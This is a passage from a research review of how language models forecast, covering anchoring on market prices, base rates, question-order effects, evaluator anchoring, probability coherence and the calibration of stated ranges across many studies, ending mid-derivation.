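| | ForecastBench market questions | MarketLiquid |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 76 | 1,610 |
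| Brier score, AIA Forecaster | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Brier score, market price | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| Best weight on the market (95% interval) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.58) | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) |
| Brier score, combination | 0.079 | 0.106 |

On ForecastBench, the system was more accurate than the market, and adding the market price made the system's forecasts slightly worse. On MarketLiquid, the market was more accurate than the system, but the combined forecast was more accurate than either, which can happen when the weaker forecaster makes different mistakes from the stronger one.

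The two weights are less certain than they look, because their intervals overlap slightly and the 1,610 MarketLiquid questions come from only 322 markets, each used at five dates. The ForecastBench weight is also hard to interpret, because the system may already have seen the price when it made the forecasts used in the regression. Those forecasts are listed with a score of 0.075, and in a separate experiment on the same questions the system scored 0.075 with the price in its prompt and 0.085 without it. If the system did see the price, the 0.14 is only the extra weight to put on the price beyond the system's own use of it.

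### Starting from a base rate

A base rate is how often similar events have happened in the past. Human forecasters often start from one and adjust for the details of the case. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether telling models to do the same helps them. They compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using 100 ForecastBench questions and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the "Base Rate First" prompt, they asked the model for the historical frequency of similar events and told it to adjust its estimate from there.

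This prompt lowered the Brier score by 0.011 in the main analysis, which was not significant. A simpler test found an improvement of 0.016, which was significant after correcting for the number of prompts (p = .036), but it treated about 390 forecasts as independent even though they came from the same 100 questions. Asking in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur had a similar effect, improving the score by 0.014 and 0.019 in the two analyses. A prompt for Bayesian reasoning, which also starts from a prior probability and updates it, clearly made forecasts worse, raising the Brier score by 0.030.

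In a second study, the researchers combined the more promising prompts and also tested the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Base Rate First made no difference when combined with step-by-step reasoning, and none of the combinations gave a robust improvement. The models had to supply the base rates themselves, so a wrong base rate could have become a misleading anchor.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gave models actual base rates. For ForecastBench questions without a market price, the prompt included the frequency for that type of question, such as 0.99 for whether a swimmer will still hold a world record. These frequencies were informative, scoring 58.3 on their own on the Brier Index, which is $100(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier}})$ and gives 50 to a forecaster who always answers 50%. Murphy's search agent scored 62.7, but the base rates had a negligible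 effect on it because it could find better data. A supplied base rate is therefore most likely to help a model that cannot look up the history.

### Showing the number or combining it afterwards

The main argument for showing a model the market price is that it can decide how much to rely on the price for each question. If important news broke after the price was recorded, a good forecaster would rely on the price less, which a formula with a fixed weight cannot do. But models don't always make this judgment well. In Alur and colleagues' experiment on the ForecastBench market questions, a model without search scored 0.116 without the price and 0.103 with it, where lower is better. Copying the price would have scored 0.096, so the model did worse by departing from it when it had little information to add.

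With search, showing the price improved the score from 0.085 to 0.075. This shows that the price was useful, but not that the prompt was the best place for it, because the comparison was with leaving the price out altogether. The experiment with GPT-4 and Claude 2 tested this more directly, and a plain average did better than the models' revisions. Those models are old, and newer ones may be better at judging how much weight to give the information they are shown.

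Hiding the price at first also makes it possible to measure how much weight the model gives it. If a model sees a price of 70% and answers 55%, its own forecast could have been 40% with a weight of 0.5 on the price, or 50% with a weight of 0.25. Someone who asks for a forecast before showing the price can combine the two numbers by formula, and can still ask for a revised forecast afterwards and calculate the weight from the change.

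The weight in the formula should come from past questions of the same kind. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) gave the crowd four times the weight of its system, a ratio chosen on separate questions. The Brier score improved from 0.149 for the crowd alone to 0.146 for the combination. On MarketLiquid, the best ratio was about two to one.

The weight can also vary by question without leaving the decision to the model. Murphy describes a formula that moves the forecast towards the crowd when repeated runs of the model disagree. With $K$ runs, it averages their log-odds and gives this average the weight

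$$\alpha = \frac{K\tau^2}{K\tau^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs and $\tau^2$ is how far the right forecast typically lies from the crowd's, both in log-odds. The crowd gets the remaining weight, $1-\alpha$. With five runs and $\tau^2 = 0.5$, the crowd's weight is about 4% if $\sigma^2$ is 0.1 and 50% if it is 2.5. When Murphy tuned a simpler rule based on the same idea, however, the best setting was no adjustment at all. The prompts in that test already contained the market price, so the rule may have had little left to correct.

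### What a visible price does to a benchmark

A market price in the prompt makes it hard to measure a model's own forecasting skill. Suppose two models would forecast 30% and 60% without seeing the price, and both give a weight of 0.8 to a price of 50% and 0.2 to their own forecast. Their answers become 46% and 52%. If the event happens, the gap between their Brier scores shrinks from 0.33 to 0.06.

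Yang and colleagues include market prices in every prompt of their main benchmark. GPT-5's Brier score of 0.184 was close to the market's 0.187, but a model with no forecasting ability could have matched the market by copying the price. On the ForecastBench leaderboard of April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, which had the crowd forecast but no search, scored 67.8 on an adjusted Brier Index. Grok 4.20, which could search and use tools, also scored 67.8, though on a different set of questions.

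It is fairer to compare a model that sees the market price with a baseline that uses the same price. Murphy's baseline submitted the market price for questions that had one and a base rate for the rest. It scored 69.9, and of the four systems compared, only Murphy's did significantly better overall, at 73.3. Most of the evidence for that difference came from questions without a market price. On questions with one, the system's 2.3-point lead was not significant.

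A test measures skill more directly when the price is hidden, provided that the model can't find it by searching. In live tests in August 2025, Alur and colleagues left prices out of the prompts and blocked the main prediction-market sites. On the 64 markets that closed in time, their system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111 (lower is better), but the difference is too small to be conclusive with so few markets. For 1,750 forecasts on markets that were still open, they used the price in place of the outcome, and the system's score improved from 0.091 without search to 0.052 with search. A system that could see the price could have gotten a perfect score on that test by copying it.

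## The order of related probability questions

When a user asks a model several related questions in one conversation, the model's own earlier answers can anchor its later ones, just as a market price in the prompt can. Some influence is desirable because the rules of probability link the answers. For example, a model that has called a recession unlikely should not then call a recession with high inflation likely. But by the chain-rule argument, a forecaster with consistent beliefs would give the same answers on average whatever the order of the questions.

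### Likelihoods before or after the posterior

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji tested question order with a problem that earlier researchers had given to people. A man and a woman who work at the same hospital are a doctor and a nurse, but the model isn't told who has which job. It estimates the probability that the man is the doctor (the prior). It is then told that one of them recently performed surgery (the man in half of the sessions, the woman in the other half) and estimates the probabilities again (the posterior). In another prompt, it estimates what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery (the likelihoods).

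Vitali and Banaji ran 420 sessions with GPT-4o and 420 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asking the likelihood question first in half of the sessions and last in the other half. They kept the whole conversation in the model's context in every session. For comparison, they reanalysed the answers of 294 people from a 2019 experiment.

Bayes' rule says what the posterior should be. Let $p$ be the prior probability that the person who performed surgery is the doctor, $d$ the share of doctors who perform surgery and $n$ the share of nurses who do. Then

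$$\text{posterior} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,n}.$$

If the prior is 50%, and 20% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery, the posterior is about 95%. If no nurses perform surgery, the second term in the denominator is zero and the posterior is 100% for any nonzero prior. Both models gave answers that imply this 100% posterior. Claude answered in all 420 sessions that 0% of nurses perform surgery, and GPT-4o did so in 99.3% of sessions, compared with 35% of people.

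| | Median prior that the man is the doctor, likelihoods first | Same, likelihoods last | Median posterior, likelihoods first | Same, likelihoods last | Size of order effect on posterior (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71% | 50% | 100% | 95% | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 73% | 95% | 99% | 0.54 |
| People | 75% | 70% | 84% | 99% | 0.33 |

The effect size $r$ compares every answer from one order with every answer from the other. It is the absolute difference between the share of pairs in which one order gives the higher answer and the share in which the other does. For Claude, all 210 posteriors were exactly 100% when the likelihoods came first, but only 55 of 210 were when the likelihoods came last. Putting the likelihoods first therefore gave the higher answer in 74% of pairs, and the rest were ties.

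Giving the likelihoods first may have made Claude both more consistent and too certain. Its likelihoods implied a posterior of 100%, and it gave that answer every time once it had written them down. But the 0% was probably too extreme. Few nurses perform surgery, and rounding that small share down to zero makes strong evidence conclusive. If the right posterior is 99%, answering 100% barely worsens the expected Brier score, but the log loss is infinite in the one case in a hundred where the answer is wrong. This interpretation could be tested by replacing the 0% in the conversation with 1% and seeing whether Claude's posterior falls to about 95%.

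GPT-4o doesn't fit this account. Its median posterior was further from 100% when the likelihoods came first, and people's posteriors moved in the same direction. The values of $r$ don't show the direction of these shifts because they have no sign. The comparison for GPT-4o is also imperfect because the two orders differed in wording. When the likelihoods came first, GPT-4o refused to estimate them until Vitali and Banaji added an instruction to give its best guess.

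In a second experiment, with 840 sessions per model, the pair were a pilot and a flight attendant, and the evidence was that one of them had talked to air traffic control. Asking for the likelihoods first raised the median posterior from 95% to 100% in both GPT-4o and Claude, but made no difference to people. The interpretation therefore fits three of the four comparisons with models. The effect in GPT-4o reversed between the two problems even though they have the same structure, so results from either one may not generalise.

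The changes in the priors are harder to defend. Under Bayes' rule, the prior doesn't depend on the likelihoods, so the share of nurses who perform surgery is no reason to change the probability that the man is the doctor. Claude's median prior rose from 50% to 71% when the likelihood question came first. In the second experiment, GPT-4o's median prior that the man was the pilot rose from 80% to 95%. Consistency can't explain these changes, because either prior is compatible with the same likelihoods. Perhaps a question about national statistics suggests to the model that the user wants a statistical answer rather than an even-handed one.

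### Two questions in one prompt

The order of questions made little difference in Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, which used 121 board games, mostly new variants of tic-tac-toe. The researchers asked models for the probability $w$ that the first player wins if the game is not a draw, and for the probability $d$ of a draw. They combined the two into the first player's expected payoff, with a win worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0:

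$$\text{payoff} = (1-d)(2w-1).$$

If $w$ is 70% and $d$ is 40%, the payoff is 0.24. Collins and colleagues swapped the order of the questions about $w$ and $d$ for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and its average payoff predictions hardly changed.

Several differences could explain why o3 was so much steadier than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It received both questions in one prompt before answering either, and it could reason about the game first. Its two answers also didn't constrain each other, since any value of $w$ is compatible with any value of $d$, whereas a posterior follows from the prior and the likelihoods.

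The payoff is also an insensitive measure of order effects. In a game that o3 rates as even, $w$ is 50% and the payoff is zero whether the probability of a draw is 10% or 90%. Changes in the two answers can also offset each other. Comparing $w$ and $d$ directly would be a stricter test. The researchers report swapping the questions only for o3.

### Matching answers to yes-or-no questions

*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) takes a subtler method of studying order from psychology and applies it to a language model. The method starts from surveys such as a Gallup poll of September 1997. Half of the respondents said whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then whether Al Gore was, and the other half answered in the opposite order. The share who said Clinton was honest and trustworthy was 50% when the question about him came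 first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, the share was 68% when his question came first and 60% when it came second.

Order clearly mattered, but the share of people who gave different answers to the two questions was almost the same, 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. People were therefore equally likely to give matching answers in both orders. This regularity is called the QQ equality, short for "quantum question", because researchers derived it from a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement. For two questions A and B, it states that

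$$q = P_{AB}(\text{answers differ}) - P_{BA}(\text{answers differ}) = 0,$$

where the subscript gives the order of asking. Earlier researchers found that it held closely in 72 datasets, mostly from national surveys. Probability theory doesn't require it, since different people answer in each order.

Kang proves that plain repetition also satisfies the equality, with no quantum mathematics. Suppose that respondents repeat their first answer with probability $r$ and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. If $a$ and $b$ are the shares who say yes to A and B when each comes first, the answers differ with probability

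$$(1-r)\bigl[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\bigr].$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves this unchanged, so $q$ is zero. With Gallup's figures and $r = 0.4$, Gore's rating should fall from 68% to 60.8% and Clinton's should rise from 50% to 57.2%, very close to what happened. But the two answers should then differ 30% of the time, and in the poll they differed only about 22% of the time, so repetition does not fully explain the results for people. A language model has its first answer in its context when it gives the second, so repetition is a plausible cause there too.

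Kang audited one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old surveys, three were versions of these with the names changed, and five were new. Kang read the model's probabilities for the two possible answers to the first question, then continued the conversation from each answer and read the probabilities for the second question. If the model answers yes to the first question with probability 0.9, and yes to the second with probability 0.8 after a yes and 0.3 after a no, its two answers differ with probability $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.21$.

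The model violated the equality on 13 of the 18 pairs and satisfied it to within 0.02 on the other five. On 14 pairs, changing the order shifted the two questions' probabilities of a yes by a combined total of more than 30 percentage points.

These counts are weak evidence of how the model combines its answers, because it was nearly certain of most of them. On 17 pairs, more than half of the probabilities that Kang measured were above 99% for one of the two answers. When asked to answer as a survey respondent, the model was still nearly certain on seven of the eight pairs tested. It behaved more like a single respondent with firm views than like the varied population that a survey samples. If every answer is certain, the two answers differ with probability 0 or 1 in each order, so whether the equality holds depends on whether a single answer flips.

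A pair of questions can satisfy the equality even when their order changes the answers. In one of the five pairs that passed, the model said yes to both questions with probability 39% and no to both with probability 61% in one order, but always said no to both in the other. The pair satisfied the equality perfectly because the two answers always matched each other in both orders.

The answer labels also mattered. In 13 pairs, the model had to answer A or B, and Kang averaged the results over both ways of assigning the letters to the options. Swapping the letters changed the verdict on four of these pairs and moved $q$ from −0.56 to 0.92 on another. The audit is therefore good evidence that both order and labels affect this model's answers, but a poor test of the equality. Kang recommends checking how spread out a model's answers are before interpreting such a test. The same check would be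 wise for Claude's 210 identical posteriors.

### Earlier scores as anchors

The same carry-over can affect evaluations, where a model often grades several qualities of a text in one reply to save money. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo scored summaries for coherence and three other qualities. Its coherence scores agreed less with experts' scores when coherence came later in the list. The researchers concluded that the model had anchored on the scores it had already given.

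That is plausible, but lower agreement with experts doesn't show that the coherence scores moved towards the earlier ones, since they might only have become noisier. Some similarity between scores is also reasonable, because a summary that is hard to follow is often poor in other ways. To isolate anchoring, an experimenter would have to change an earlier score while leaving the text unchanged. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also several generations old, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in current models.

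*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses a design of this kind, though the earlier score comes from another judge. A model scores a text from 0 to 5, and the prompt may include a score from a previous round of revision. The experimenters draw that score at random from below 4, so it carries no information about the text. They compare a prompt with no history, one that mentions only that the text is a revision, and one that also gives the old score. If the average scores were 3.6, 3.5 and 3.1, the total effect would be −0.5, with −0.1 from mentioning the revision and −0.4 from the number. Without the second prompt, an experimenter could mistake stricter scoring of revised texts for anchoring.

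Carry-over is costly when someone asks for a second score in order to average it with the first. Suppose two judges have independent errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$. The average of their scores has an error variance of $\sigma^2/2$. If the second judge instead sees the first score and moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards it, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,(1 + w^2).$$

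With $w = 0.5$, this is $0.625\,\sigma^2$, so a quarter of the second judge's benefit is lost. The gap between the two scores also halves, which makes the judges look more reliable than they are.

### One conversation or several

Asking each question in a new conversation removes the earlier answers from the prompt. Zhu and Griffiths did this in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) to find out how well a model's probabilities fit together. They asked about related events independently and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

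$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0.$$

If a model's probabilities are coherent, $P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B)$ equals zero. A model that gives these four probabilities as 60%, 50%, 40% and 80% gets −10 percentage points instead. Several such checks are needed because a single one can miss incoherence. For example, a model that answers 50% to every question passes this check but violates the rule that $P(A)$ equals $P(A \text{ and } B)$ plus $P(A \text{ and not } B)$.

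According to Jhang's summary, Zhu and Griffiths found that language models gave incoherent probabilities, with smaller discrepancies in larger models. Jhang also cites a 2026 study of the related error of rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. GPT-5 made this error in 18.8% of judgments and people in 58.5%.

Random variation can create some of these errors when the questions are separate. If each of the four answers in the sum varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the sum has a standard deviation of 6, even if the model is coherent on average. Counting violations is especially misleading when the probabilities are nearly equal. If a model's answers for "B" and for "A and B" both average 2%, the second will often exceed the first by chance. Averaging the signed differences over many questions or repeated runs avoids this problem.

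Jhang designed an experiment to compare asking a model for four related probabilities in four separate calls with asking for all four in one reply. One item describes a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz, and the questions include how likely he is to drive a truck for a living and how likely he is to drive a truck and belong to a birdwatching club. The combination can't be more likely than truck driving alone. Jhang points out that the single reply makes this constraint visible, because a model that has just written 2% for truck driver has that figure in context when it estimates the combination.

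Coherent answers in one conversation are therefore weaker evidence of a single underlying opinion than coherent answers across separate conversations. They are also not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a model gives three candidates in an election 50%, 40% and 30% in separate conversations. These add up to 120%, and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives about 42%, 33% and 25%. In a single conversation, the model might say 60%, 25% and 15%, which add up to 100% but could be further from the truth. In another of Jhang's experiments, asking about three options that covered all the possibilities together and rescaling the answers gave a limited improvement in one measure of error, but Jhang could not confirm any gain in accuracy.

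A user can also ask for the inputs in separate conversations and calculate the linked probability by formula, which keeps one input from influencing another. In the hospital problem, however, this doesn't correct Claude's overconfidence. Its median prior was 50% when that was the first question, and its estimate for nurses was 0% whether that question came first or last. Bayes' rule turns these into a posterior of 100%, the same answer Claude gave without the formula. The calculation does show the user which input is responsible, and asking how many nurses in 10,000 perform surgery would let the model give an answer between 0% and 1%.

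## How often a model's stated ranges contain the true value

The ranges that language models state are usually too narrow. In published tests, the overall share of a model's ranges that contained the true value has been as low as 6% for 95% ranges and as high as 83% for 80% ranges. This variation seems to depend at least as much on the questions as on the model.

### Ranges that barely respond to the requested level

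In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give wider ranges when a user asks for more certainty. They collected 3,262 questions about company finances, 2,058 from medical exams and 1,606 from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. All the questions had numerical answers. They told GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini to give a lower and an upper bound and to be 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% sure that the answer lay between them. The models answered each question five times at each confidence level. The table shows how often the ranges contained the true answer at three of the levels.

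| Model and questions | 60% requested | 80% requested | 95% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, finance | 7.4% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, medical | 49.4% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU | 60.0% | 59.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, finance | 17.0% | 18.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 60.4% | 60.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, MMLU | 68.9% | 68.1% | 67.1% |

GPT-4o mini's ranges for the finance questions were the only ones that contained the true value noticeably more often at the 95% level than at the 60% level, and the gain was just four percentage points. On MMLU, the same model's ranges were too wide for a 60% level and too narrow for a 95% level. Whether a model counts as overprecise can therefore depend on which level the researcher requests.

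Bahaj and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the requested confidence level and the width of the ranges. This is weaker evidence than the flat coverage, because a few enormous ranges can hide a correlation, and the answers to the MMLU questions go up to 9.8 trillion.

The kind of question may explain part of the flatness. Many exam questions have an exact answer that the model must calculate. If it uses the wrong formula, its range will surround the wrong number, and a moderately wider range will still miss. The finance questions came from company reports, but the prompt template had a place only for the question, not the report. If the models never saw the reports, they had little chance of estimating well, but they could still have given very wide ranges.

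Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found similarly flat coverage at higher confidence levels in *LLMs are Overconfident*. Their benchmark, FermiEval, uses questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, whose answers are powers of ten. One question is how many pounds of ants there are on Earth (about $10^{11}$). The model replies with two whole-number exponents, so its range might run from $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$. The 99% ranges of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model contained the listed answer only about 65% of the time on average. GPT-4o mini's coverage was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at the 95% level and 64% at the 99% level.

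Restricting the bounds to whole exponents should have raised the models' coverage. A well-calibrated model would have to round its ranges outwards to include at least 90% of the probability, so its coverage would tend to be above 90%.

Some of the misses, however, come from errors in the answer key. The key gives $10^{13}$ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. But the state has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny covers about 2.85 square centimetres, so the correct number is about $4 \times 10^{14}$. A model that answered $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ would be correct, but its answer would be scored as a miss. This is one of only four example questions in the paper, so errors in the key may not be rare.

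Qin and Andriushchenko asked three newer models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. All three gave wider ranges at higher levels, but did not widen them enough, so their coverage fell further short of the requested level as that level rose.

Coverage also rose when the prompt asked for a 90% range instead of a range with no stated level, from 68.2% to 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 67.0% to 73.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval score on the logarithmic scale improved from 11.4 to 7.3 for GPT-5.4 and from 10.7 to 7.0 for Opus, so the benefit of fewer misses far outweighed any loss of sharpness. The comparison doesn't show whether the models used the 90% figure or only treated it as a request for caution. Asking for a 60% range as well would help distinguish these two explanations.

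### Population statistics and news forecasts

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest coverage in recent models. The researchers asked eleven models for 400 statistics, 100 from each of four sources: a personality survey, the US health survey NHANES, a database of health figures by country, and the jobs website Glassdoor. One question asked what percentage of people from Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers calculated most of the answers from raw data so that a model could not simply recall a published figure.

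The models gave estimates with 95% ranges, which contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and reasoning effort. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The figure for GPT-5.2 was 20.0%.

Much of the difference between the two Claude models comes from the accuracy of their estimates. Opus's estimates were typically off by about 23% of the true value, and Haiku's by about 90%. A model with inaccurate estimates isn't necessarily overprecise, because it can still reach 95% coverage by giving wide enough ranges. To do that, Haiku would have needed to account for how inaccurate its estimates were.

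The wording of the request may have made the ranges narrower. The prompt asked for a "95% confidence interval", which for a survey result usually reflects only the error from questioning a sample instead of everyone. If 40% of 2,000 respondents say that they have smoked, this interval is about 38% to 42%. A model could give both 20% and 60% a substantial probability and still write a range that narrow, because published survey results often have intervals of about that width.

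Renda and colleagues also used NHANES and Glassdoor, but told models to express their uncertainty about the population figure, not the variation between individuals. The resulting distributions were too narrow for the health statistics but too wide for the Glassdoor ones. The two teams used different models and asked for different statistics, so the wording may not be why their results differ. Giving one model both versions of the request for the same statistics would test this directly.

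Coverage was much higher in *QuantSightBench*, where models could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% range. Coverage was lowest for DeepSeek v3.2, at 61.5%, and highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 79.1%, with Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors.

Some of these questions were easier than real forecasts. One asked how much climate finance developed countries had agreed to provide annually by 2035. Governments had settled on $300 billion in November 2024, well before the period the questions were supposed to cover. Another asked how many people had died in an Air India crash in June 2025. A model that found such an answer in the articles could give a very narrow range and still be right. Coverage on questions about the future may therefore be lower than the overall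 figures.

### Tests of later models

The best results so far come from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave models the plans that economists had registered before running experiments and asked them to forecast the results, such as how many percentage points a pricing scheme would add to the probability that a visitor buys something. The full sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Each model forecast only results that became public after its reported knowledge cutoff, and none could search the web.

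The models gave the 10th and 90th percentiles of their forecasts, which together form an 80% range. These ranges contained the true value 74.7% to 82.9% of the time for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The rate for the older GPT-5.1 was 65.3%, the only one significantly different from 80%. However, the sample for GPT-6 Astra was only 21 papers, and forecasts for the same paper tend to be right or wrong together, so a modest shortfall in the newer models could have gone undetected.

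It probably helped that the prompt told the models to allow for both their uncertainty about the effect and the random error in the study's estimate. It probably also helped that most effects were small, so the models could predict the rough scale of the answer. A forecaster could reach 80% coverage by giving the same well-chosen range for every question. The models' errors were generally larger where their ranges were wider, which is more impressive because a fixed range could not achieve this.

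Qin and Andriushchenko report the same pattern for news forecasts, but part of it comes from how they measured it. They divided both the width of the range and the error by the true value, so a small true value tends to make both results large. Vivalt avoided this problem by measuring widths and errors in standard deviations of the outcome.

Other tests from 2026 show much larger shortfalls. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), 80% ranges for the results of machine-learning experiments contained the actual result only 45.8% to 53.5% of the time, depending on the context in the prompt. Among experiments with results at least 0.01 above or below zero, coverage was between 24.4% and 30.8%. In a related test, the average width of ranges for a model's accuracy doubled from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, but coverage rose only from 59.2% to 61.3%. Most of the extra width must have gone to ranges that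 already contained the result or were so far from it that they still missed.

GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that did well on economics experiments, did poorly in a test of data analysis. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave AI agents an invented story, such as one about irrigation and soil erosion, along with a table of simulated data and tools to analyse it. GPT-6 Astra's 95% ranges contained the true value 46% of the time. Some variables in these tables were available only as noisy measurements. An agent that used a standard formula for its range may have allowed for the limited number of rows but not for the noise or the possibility that it had chosen the wrong method.

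### Why the figures differ

Comparing results for the same model shows how much depends on the task:

| Model | Lower coverage | Higher coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 21% for 95% ranges (finance questions) | 67% for 95% ranges (MMLU) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% for 95% ranges (population statistics) | 73% for 90% ranges (news forecasts) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46% for 95% ranges (data analysis) | 75% to 83% for 80% ranges (economics experiments) |

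These gaps are about as large as those between the best and worst models on the same task, which were 33 percentage points for population statistics and 18 for news forecasts. Knowing that a model's 95% ranges cover 43% of true values on one set of questions therefore does little to predict its coverage on others. Measuring coverage on past questions of the same kind would give a better estimate to anyone who plans to rely on the model's ranges.

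Differences in access to information are one likely reason for the gaps. Claude Opus 4.5 received background on each question for the news forecasts in the table, and GPT-6 Astra received the researchers' plans for the economics experiments. For the population statistics, the models had only what they had learned in training.

Coverage also tends to be lower when the answer is large. In *QuantSightBench*, it was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10 but below 65% for most when the answer was above 100,000. Bahaj and colleagues found that coverage also fell for finance questions with answers far from zero. Perhaps a range that is wide enough looks absurd when the numbers are large. A range of 2 million to 6 million people in a city suggests ignorance, whereas a range of 2 to 6 farms in a village seems reasonable, although the relative width is the same.

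Newer models have improved, though this progress is harder to isolate. The clearest evidence comes from giving different generations the same questions. On economics experiments released since January 2026, GPT-5.1's ranges contained the true value much less often than the requested 80% of the time, while those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 came close to 80%. The newest generation still has this problem, as GPT-6 Astra's ranges in data analysis show.

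### More reasoning and web search

Researchers disagree about whether more reasoning improves a model's ranges. Qin and Andriushchenko varied the reasoning effort of four models that received background information but could not search. The table shows how often the models' 90% ranges contained the true value.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
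| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

They conclude that more effort generally helps. But with about 1,000 questions, the difference between two of these figures has a standard error of up to two percentage points. Only Claude Opus 4.5's seven-point improvement is clearly larger than chance would produce.

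Hobor and colleagues found that nine reasoning models gave wider ranges with more reasoning effort, but how often those ranges contained the true value did not differ significantly between low, medium and high effort (p = 0.25).

Missing answers make this pooled result hard to interpret. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions, mostly because it reached its 2,000-token limit before answering. The few questions it did answer seem to have been easy, since its typical error was 5.9%, compared with 24.2% at high effort, when it answered every question. In such a comparison, more reasoning appears harmful even if it makes no difference to any single question.

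The Claude models allow a fairer comparison because they answered about the same share of questions at every level of effort. Claude Opus 4.5's typical error was 23.6% at low effort and 22.9% at high effort, and Haiku's stayed at around 90%. But more reasoning made a large difference to the estimates of at least one model, GPT-5.2. Its error fell from 70.6% to 37.3%, while its share of invalid answers changed only slightly.

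The two studies can both be right, because reasoning can combine facts in the prompt, and Qin and Andriushchenko supplied background for each news question, but it can't supply a fact about German personality scores that the model never learned. The results from exam questions fit this explanation. When Bahaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to reason step by step, its average coverage rose from 68.0% to 80.5% on MMLU, where many answers can be worked out, but only from 18.3% to 20.2% on the finance questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly improved on either, so a model also has to reason well enough to benefit. Renda and colleagues, whose models had to estimate obscure statistics from memory, found that reasoning effort made no important difference.

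Findings about search are similarly conflicting. In *QuantSightBench*, access to news articles improved coverage, most of all for weaker models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. But coverage was about 86% on questions where the model finished after one round of searching and 65% where it took five. Models presumably searched longer on harder questions, so the lower coverage doesn't mean that the additional searches were harmful.

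Hobor and colleagues, however, found that web search made estimates worse. They let models run up to five searches per question on 25 questions from each source and compared the answers with the same models' earlier answers without search. The paper's methods section lists six models for this test, but its results cover only four. With search, the estimate was closer to the truth on 39.8% of the questions. The typical error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by about half for GPT-5.2, but that result is based on 32 questions and could be due to chance.

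This is probably because the web contains the answers to news questions but not the statistics the researchers calculated themselves. A search for the share of a particular group of Americans with high cholesterol will probably find a figure for another group, another year or another definition of "high". That figure could act as an anchor, but testing this would require checking whether the models' estimates moved towards the numbers they found. The experiment measured only the accuracy of the estimates, so it is unclear how search affected coverage.

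### The theory that a model sees only a slice of its distribution

Epstein and colleagues propose a theory, which they call the perception tunnel, of why coverage is low and barely changes with the requested level. Suppose a model has inferred a probability distribution $F$ for the answer. Under this theory, the model uses only one slice of $F$ each time someone asks, as if that slice were the whole distribution. The slice always contains the same share $b$ of the probability but starts at a random point $I$ between 0 and $1-b$.

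If a user asks for a range with nominal level $1-\alpha$, the model gives the points that cut off $\alpha/2$ of the slice at each end. In the full distribution, these bounds lie at

$$F(l) = I + b\,\frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad F(u) = I + b\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right).$$

The probability between them is the difference,

$$F(u) - F(l) = b\,(1-\alpha).$$

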